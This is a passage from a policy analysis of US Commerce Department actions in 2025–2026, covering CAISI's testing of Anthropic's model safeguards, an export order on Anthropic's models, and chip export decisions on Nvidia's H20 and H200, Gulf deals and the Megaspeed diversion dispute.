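This good news for Anthropic came from the company itself, so a report from CAISI would have been more convincing, particularly if it had explained how hard the testers tried to get past the safeguards. But officials had told CAISI earlier in June to pause its public reports, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*.

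The verdict is also awkward for Lutnick. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that the order was based on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model." Asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he said that risk assessment was done elsewhere in the department and named CAISI (S&P Global, 2026). But if CAISI considered the old safeguards extraordinarily strong, it is hard to see how its work supported the order. CAISI may have changed its mind after more testing, or officials may have cared more about the model's abilities than about its safeguards.

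In the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), four members of the House, two from each party, asked Lutnick on June 18 for the technical evaluations behind his export order on Anthropic's models and the names of the organisations that had prepared them. They also asked whether other models had the same abilities, whether he had skipped a consultation that the law requires for new controls, and what Anthropic had to do to get the order lifted.

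CAISI had no power to issue orders. Anthropic had agreed to the tests voluntarily, and CAISI could not make the company fix a weakness or delay a release. It also could not lift the controls once it was satisfied with the safeguards, because only BIS could impose or remove a licence requirement. CAISI and BIS are both part of Lutnick's department, so he could turn CAISI's technical findings into an order or issue an order without them.

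He also did not need approval from the other departments that review ordinary licence applications, because "is informed" letters do not require it, according to Kessler. The order affected hundreds of millions of people but went through less formal review than an application to export a small shipment of chips. Representative Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, complained that the administration was making major policy through private letters instead of public rules that apply to everyone.

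The episode has probably made it harder for developers to refuse voluntary testing, because they now know that an export order can cut off their foreign customers overnight. Kessler told the committee that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the process in Trump's June order.

The government could have restricted models in more predictable ways. Mayer Brown suggested BIS could publish a control with technical thresholds, so that developers would know in advance which models it covered. Anthropic wanted Congress to pass a law. Days before the order, Amodei had argued that the government should be able to block dangerous models, with independent assessments and protection against political favouritism.

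### CAISI's leadership and the Super Intelligence Force

CAISI had lost two directors since April and was poorly placed to take on a bigger role. PYMNTS's *US AI Safety Chief Chris Fall Resigns After 3 Months* (2026) cites a report by The Hill that the White House forced out Collin Burns because of his ties to Anthropic. The Commerce Department gave no reason for Chris Fall's resignation on July 20, though The Hill reported that his post had always been temporary. Arvind Raman, a former dean of engineering at Purdue University who had just become director of NIST, became CAISI's acting head while keeping his NIST job. CAISI still had no permanent leader in November.

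CAISI also has little protection from the White House. Congress did not give it powers or duties of its own, so Lutnick could rename it with a press statement, and officials could remove its director and stop its reports without changing a law. When the White House announced Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for finding and fixing software flaws, it did not name CAISI among the agencies involved.

On October 4, 2026, Trump named the leaders of another body, his Super Intelligence Force. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, heads it with three other officials, and Lutnick is not among them. Vice President Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent are also members, according to *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026).

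The Force and CAISI, by then renamed CAISSI, officially have different jobs. The Force is to consult AI companies, consumers, religious groups and operators of critical infrastructure, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). NIST still describes CAISSI as the industry's main contact for testing commercial systems. CAISSI also still writes guidance, including a draft, open for comment until February 2027, on measuring "uplift," or how much a model improves someone's ability to do a task.

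In practice the division is less clear. The administration has asked senior CAISSI staff to report to the White House. In September Trump asked AI companies to police themselves under a voluntary safety pact, but as of November his administration had not said how it would check that they were. CAISSI has the testers to do the checking and the Force has the political influence, but neither can compel a company. Like CAISSI, the Force has no statutory authority, as Stan (2026) observed in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*. The government would still need BIS, or another agency with legal powers, to compel companies.

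### The promise to innovators

In June 2025, Lutnick promised that national security would no longer be used as a pretext for limiting innovators, though he still expected AI systems to meet national security standards. A year later, his order took a leading American model off the market.

Lutnick can argue that he applied the exception he had announced. Cybersecurity was one of the "demonstrable risks" he had told CAISI to focus on, and the government had received a report of an actual weakness in a model with dangerous abilities. Export controls have long covered software and technical knowledge as well as goods. The order was also temporary, and he lifted it after Anthropic strengthened the safeguards.

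Lutnick's critics think he did what he had accused Biden's officials of doing. The R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* argued that the order contradicted the administration's own approach to AI, and that every model, like all software, has weaknesses that need fixing. Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* pointed out that the White House had chosen a voluntary system and disclaimed mandatory licensing ten days earlier.

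The critics have the better case, mostly because of how Lutnick acted. He had reserved the right to hold models to national security standards, and hacking is an obvious subject for one, but a company cannot meet a standard that does not yet exist. Anthropic had taken part in government testing before the release, and it could not have learned from any published rule that Fable 5's safeguards were too weak. When Lutnick lifted the controls, he still did not say how strong the next model's safeguards would have to be.

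## Chip sales to China and the government's share of the revenue

In May 2025 BIS dropped the AI diffusion rule, which the Biden administration had issued in its last days. The rule would have let close allies buy advanced American chips freely, kept the ban on sales to China, and set limits for most other countries. BIS said the rule was too complicated and would damage relations with the countries it limited. The administration then negotiated the biggest foreign chip sales individually.

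On the same day, BIS warned companies that using Huawei's Ascend chips "anywhere in the world" could break American export law. The chips are the main Chinese rivals to Nvidia's, and BIS reasoned that Huawei had probably made them with American technology and without a licence. It soon removed the words "anywhere in the world" but kept the legal claim. BIS plainly wanted other countries to keep using American chips, but the administration took longer to decide whether China should have them too.

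### The H20 and the "addicted" argument

Nvidia designed the H20 to fall just under the limits on sales to China. It has about a seventh of the raw computing power of the H100, an older high-end Nvidia chip, but its memory is slightly faster. This makes it poor for training a large model but quite good for running one, which requires repeatedly reading the model's weights from memory. According to an April 2025 letter to Lutnick, posted on the Senate Banking Committee's website, reasoning models such as DeepSeek's R1 had raised demand for the H20 because they produce better answers by doing more computing while they answer.

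The Trump administration changed course on Nvidia's H20 chip more than once in 2025. In early April it shelved a plan to restrict the chip after a dinner at Mar-a-Lago, Trump's Florida club, according to WBHM's *Trump administration backs off Nvidia’s ‘H20’ chip crackdown after Mar-a-Lago dinner*, an NPR story. Within days Nvidia disclosed that it would need a licence after all. The requirement left the company with billions of dollars' worth of unsold chips, Quartz reported. In July Nvidia said the government had promised to grant the licences.

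Lutnick explained the July reversal on CNBC. He called the H20 Nvidia's fourth-best chip and said the United States should sell China enough chips that its developers became "addicted" to the American technology stack, meaning American chips and the software and services used with them.

The argument starts from the fact that many Chinese developers prefer Nvidia's chips, largely because they already write for CUDA, Nvidia's programming software. Moving that code to another company's chips is expensive, so they tend to stay. Each H20 sold in China is also supposed to deprive Huawei of an order, along with money and experience it could have used to improve. The United States would stay ahead because American companies keep the better chips, and it would gain customers it could threaten to cut off.

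The claim about CUDA is right, but the claim about lost orders is much more doubtful, because Huawei has had more trouble making enough chips than finding buyers. As long as that is true, Chinese companies will buy H20s as well as whatever Huawei can make, so the American chips add to China's computing power without replacing any of it. China's government would also keep funding a domestic chip industry even if every developer in the country preferred Nvidia.

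The threat to cut China off also has a drawback. Washington had just shown in April that it was willing to stop sales overnight, which gave Chinese companies a good reason to prepare for another halt.

Beijing reacted quickly. Its regulators summoned Nvidia at the end of July over possible backdoors in the H20, and officials then discouraged companies from buying it. The Financial Times reported that some Chinese leaders had found Lutnick's remarks insulting. A government that can tell its companies what not to buy can also stop them from becoming dependent, although Lutnick could say that Beijing's reaction proves his point, since it evidently saw dependence as a danger.

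Lutnick also justified the H20 sales to CNBC as part of a deal to get rare-earth magnets from China. American manufacturers needed the magnets, but his position had changed greatly since his confirmation hearing six months earlier, when he told senators that China should stop using American tools to compete with the United States.

### The 15 percent share

BIS had issued no licences for the H20 by the start of August, and thousands of other applications were stuck as staff left, according to The Standard's *Uncertainty around Nvidia chip exports to Beijing*, which cited Reuters. Then Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, met Trump, and BIS began issuing licences within days. In return, Nvidia agreed to pay the government 15 percent of its revenue from H20 sales to China. AMD, Nvidia's main American rival, agreed to the same terms for its MI308 chip. Trump said he had asked Huang for 20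 percent and settled for 15.

The government would get $150 million on $1 billion of sales. Because the charge is on revenue, it takes a larger share of profit. If those chips cost $500 million to make, the charge would reduce the company's gross profit by 30 percent, from $500 million to $350 million.

Trump said he wanted the money for the country. Lutnick made a similar case for the Intel stake, arguing that taxpayers should get something for what they put in, but that argument applies less well to Nvidia, which got only permission to sell, not taxpayers' money. Taking 15 percent of the price does not reduce any risk the H20 poses to national security, and if it poses none, there was little reason to require a licence. The arrangement also gives the government a financial interest in approving sales that BIS is supposed to judge on security grounds.

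The revenue share was also legally doubtful. The Constitution says that "No Tax or Duty shall be laid on Articles exported from any State." In *United States v. United States Shoe Corp.* (1998), the Supreme Court struck down a harbour charge on exports because it was based on the value of the cargo rather than the services exporters used. A percentage of revenue is likewise based on the value of the sale. The Export Control Reform Act also forbids charging a fee in connection with a licence application.

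The administration's best answer is that the companies agreed to pay, which would make the arrangement a contract rather than a tax or a fee. But they agreed in order to get licences that are free by law. The companies with the clearest grounds to sue also wanted the licences, so a legal challenge was never likely.

Nvidia told investors in late August 2025 that officials expected the 15 percent but had not published a regulation requiring it. The company had sold no H20s to customers in China that quarter. In the next quarter it sold about $50 million worth, on which the government's share would have been $7.5 million at most. It is unclear whether the government collected anything from either company.

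### The H200

On December 8, 2025, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved customers in China and that the U.S. government would take 25 percent of the revenue. The H200 has more than six times the raw computing power of the H20, so Lutnick's point about selling China only the fourth-best chip no longer applied.

Trump made the decision, which Lutnick had said in November was on the president's desk. Lutnick's Commerce Department wrote the terms. In January 2026, BIS published a rule that it would review H200 applications case by case instead of presuming it would refuse them. Under the rule, a seller can ship to China no more than half of what it sells to American customers, and an independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips first.

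The testing requirement also makes the 25 percent easier to collect. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, so chips bound for China first enter the United States for testing, where the January chip tariff applies. An importer owes $250 million on $1 billion worth of these chips. Congress can tax imports, so the tariff has a much sounder legal basis than the August arrangement, although a court might still ask whether a duty on goods that are only passing through is in effect an export tax.

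The administration justified the H200 decision partly by pointing to Huawei's progress. Officials had reportedly found that Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 system performed as well as Nvidia's NVL72, and had estimated that Huawei could make "a few million" of its Ascend 910C chips in 2026. The House Select Committee on China (2025) objected in a letter to Lutnick that CloudMatrix matches the Nvidia system only by using more than five times as many chips.

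The production estimate matters more than the comparison of systems. If Huawei can make millions of good chips, American sales would take orders away from it, as Lutnick's argument requires. If it can't, the H200s give China computing power that it could not get otherwise.

Lutnick defended the licence terms more than the decision to allow the sales. He told a hearing in February that the conditions were very detailed and that Nvidia "must live with" them, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Nvidia must live with guardrails around its AI chip sales to China* (2026). When asked whether he trusted the Chinese to respect limits on the chips' use, he deferred to Trump.

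In April Lutnick told senators that no H200s had been sold to China yet. Disagreements over terms in both countries had held up shipments, according to Devdiscourse's *Nvidia has not yet sold its H200 AI chips to China*. Senator Chris Coons, a Democrat, said at the hearing that the administration was giving China "incredibly powerful chips that they don't otherwise have access to," as the Washington Examiner's *Lutnick says US isn't sending China 'best chips' despite Chinese demand* reported. In May Coons wrote to ask Lutnick how many H200s BIS had licensed, a number Lutnick had not given in his answer about sales.

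### The Gulf deals and the affiliates rule

Lutnick also used chip exports to win investment. In June 2025 he told senators that allies could buy AI chips if approved American companies ran the data centres. Asianet Newsable reported that the United Arab Emirates had agreed to invest a dollar in the United States for every dollar it spent on chips, and that Lutnick held up its licences until it had settled those investments. In November 2025 the department approved up to 35,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips, which are newer than the H200, for each of G42 in the UAE and Humain in Saudi Arabia. The dependence argument is stronger in the Gulf than in China, because neither Gulf country has a chipmaker like Huawei to protect.

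Trump had meanwhile told Lutnick to set up an AI exports program, in which groups of American companies, with government help, offer foreign buyers packages of chips, models and cloud services. But BIS still had to license the chips. By April 2026, a staff shortage and a lack of policy direction at the bureau were putting the export push at risk, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump’s AI Chip Export Push Stymied by Bureaucratic Bottleneck* (2026).

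BIS keeps an Entity List of foreign companies that need a licence to buy American technology, but a listed company could get around it by buying through a subsidiary. In September 2025 BIS's affiliates rule extended the restrictions to any company at least half owned by listed companies, which affected thousands of Chinese firms. China responded with broad controls on rare earths, and in November the two governments agreed to a truce that suspended the rule for a year.

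Lutnick told senators in April 2026 that the rule was smart, but he appeared to back away from a pledge to bring it back when the year ended, The Standard reported. Instead, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) extended the suspension to January 10, 2027. On the day of that extension, China gave 16 American companies and organisations another two months' relief from its own export controls, according to Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026).

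### The Megaspeed dispute

In November 2026 Lutnick's handling of chip exports became a scandal centred on Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that American officials suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Huang resigned from Nvidia on November 12 amid reports about his ties to a former Megaspeed executive whom American intelligence suspected of spying for China. Megaspeed had said in December 2025 there was "no evidence" of illicit exports, and it maintained that it took American export law seriously.

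Citing six unnamed sources, Caputo and Curi (2026) reported in the Axios article *Scoop* that Trump had approved action against suspected diversion in May, August and November, and that Lutnick had stalled it. The sources said that Lutnick argued in the Oval Office on November 5 that the controls would "start a trade war with China," that Trump told officials to go ahead anyway, and that Lutnick then offered to come back with options. A Commerce spokesperson denied that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had confronted Lutnick over Megaspeed at an earlier meeting that day, and did not immediately comment on the rest.

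Bessent made part of the complaint on the record, telling CNBC that the Treasury, State and Defense departments and the US Trade Representative had wanted Megaspeed on the Entity List for months, but that Commerce "has the pen." He also said Trump had made clear that China should get no Nvidia chips above the H100, according to Associated Press' *Bessent blames Commerce's Lutnick for not restricting Nvidia chip exports to China* (2026). That limit seems inconsistent with Trump's approval of the H200, which is a better chip than the H100.

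Lutnick had reason to worry about a trade war, because China had retaliated against the affiliates rule a year earlier. But a commerce secretary who loses that argument in front of the president is supposed to carry out the decision, and Lutnick did not do so if the Axios account is accurate.

The New York Times reported, citing unnamed officials, that Nvidia's general counsel contacted the Commerce Department's Megaspeed investigators in August 2025 and said that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, had given permission. Commerce then halted the inquiry, according to *Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia’s lawyer stepped in* (Stanciuc, 2026). The department says it acted "strictly by the book."

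The Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026) responded with a joint timeline. Commerce opened the investigation in 2024, before Lutnick took office. In May 2025 its investigators asked Nvidia for sales records, and in June they inspected Megaspeed with the Singapore police and interviewed its chief executive. The Justice Department then took over the criminal case. The two departments credited Lutnick's leadership but did not address the reported call from Nvidia's lawyer or explain why Megaspeed was still not on the Entity List.

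In a letter the same week, Senator Cantwell accused Lutnick of resisting other departments' warnings and suspending the investigation. She said the suspension had let Megaspeed keep acquiring chips, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Tells Lutnick* (2026). But according to the official timeline, Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list in June 2025, so any later purchases would have had to come through somebody else.

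Cantwell also complained that Chinese companies could rent advanced American chips in other countries' data centres. The New York Times had reported that Lutnick resisted cancelling a $7 billion deal for Oracle to lease chips to the Chinese company Tencent (Rogelberg, 2026, *Scott Bessent says Treasury wanted to blacklist Megaspeed 'for months'*).

BIS had already moved to close this gap. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the new rule requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that provide significant computing to companies headquartered in China. Because the requirement applies to the chips, BIS largely avoids the question of whether remote use counts as an export, which made the order on Anthropic's models so doubtful. BIS announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed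 BIS to issue it. That is an odd thing for an agency to publicise, and it suggests that the White House had stopped waiting for Lutnick.

On November 23 BIS put Megaspeed and six related companies on the Entity List. It cited a "significant risk" that they were or would become involved in diversion, but *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) pointed out that BIS did not say any diversion had taken place. Prosecutors had announced no charges as of December 1. The listing weakens one possible defence of the delay, because BIS evidently did not need to wait for the criminal case to finish.

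### The licence records

On November 19 Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, released licence records for Nvidia and AMD. *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) reports that companies had asked to sell 3.4 million AI chips to China and that BIS had approved more than 879,000, about a quarter. The committee said that Nvidia had also asked to supply some Chinese customers through possible smuggling fronts.

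The approvals ran from December 2025 to May 2026, so BIS was already licensing chips when Lutnick told senators in April that none had been sold. His answer may still have been accurate, because the entries are labeled "Approved, not shipped," according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026). It is unclear how many chips reached China.

Tencent got approval for 150,000 chips and Alibaba for 75,000. Both are on the Pentagon's list of alleged Chinese military companies. The list does not itself ban chip sales, and the Pentagon added some buyers to it only after BIS had approved their licences, according to Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026).

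The quality of the reviews is a bigger concern. Raw Story's *'Simply no way'* (2026) reports that Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations noticed that the risk of diversion was rated "low" in every application, and doubted that Commerce had seriously checked. McGuire also cited a report in The Information that Commerce had approved some H200 licences over objections from the State, Energy and Defense departments, on the grounds that the usual joint review did not apply. If that is right, Lutnick's department removed the main outside check on its decisions.

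Critics have also asked whether Lutnick had reasons to favour Nvidia. Cantor Fitzgerald held about $1.2 billion in Nvidia stock while Lutnick ran the firm, before his nomination, and he later became friendly with Huang, according to CBS News' *Lutnick should have prevented the diversion of sensitive Nvidia AI chips*. Financial firms hold shares for many reasons, including their clients' trades, so the figure does not measure Lutnick's own stake. The holding raises a fair question about his motives, but it is not evidence that it influenced any decision. The Department of Commerce (2026) announced that Lutnick had agreed to testify voluntarily before the Senate Banking Committee on December 17.
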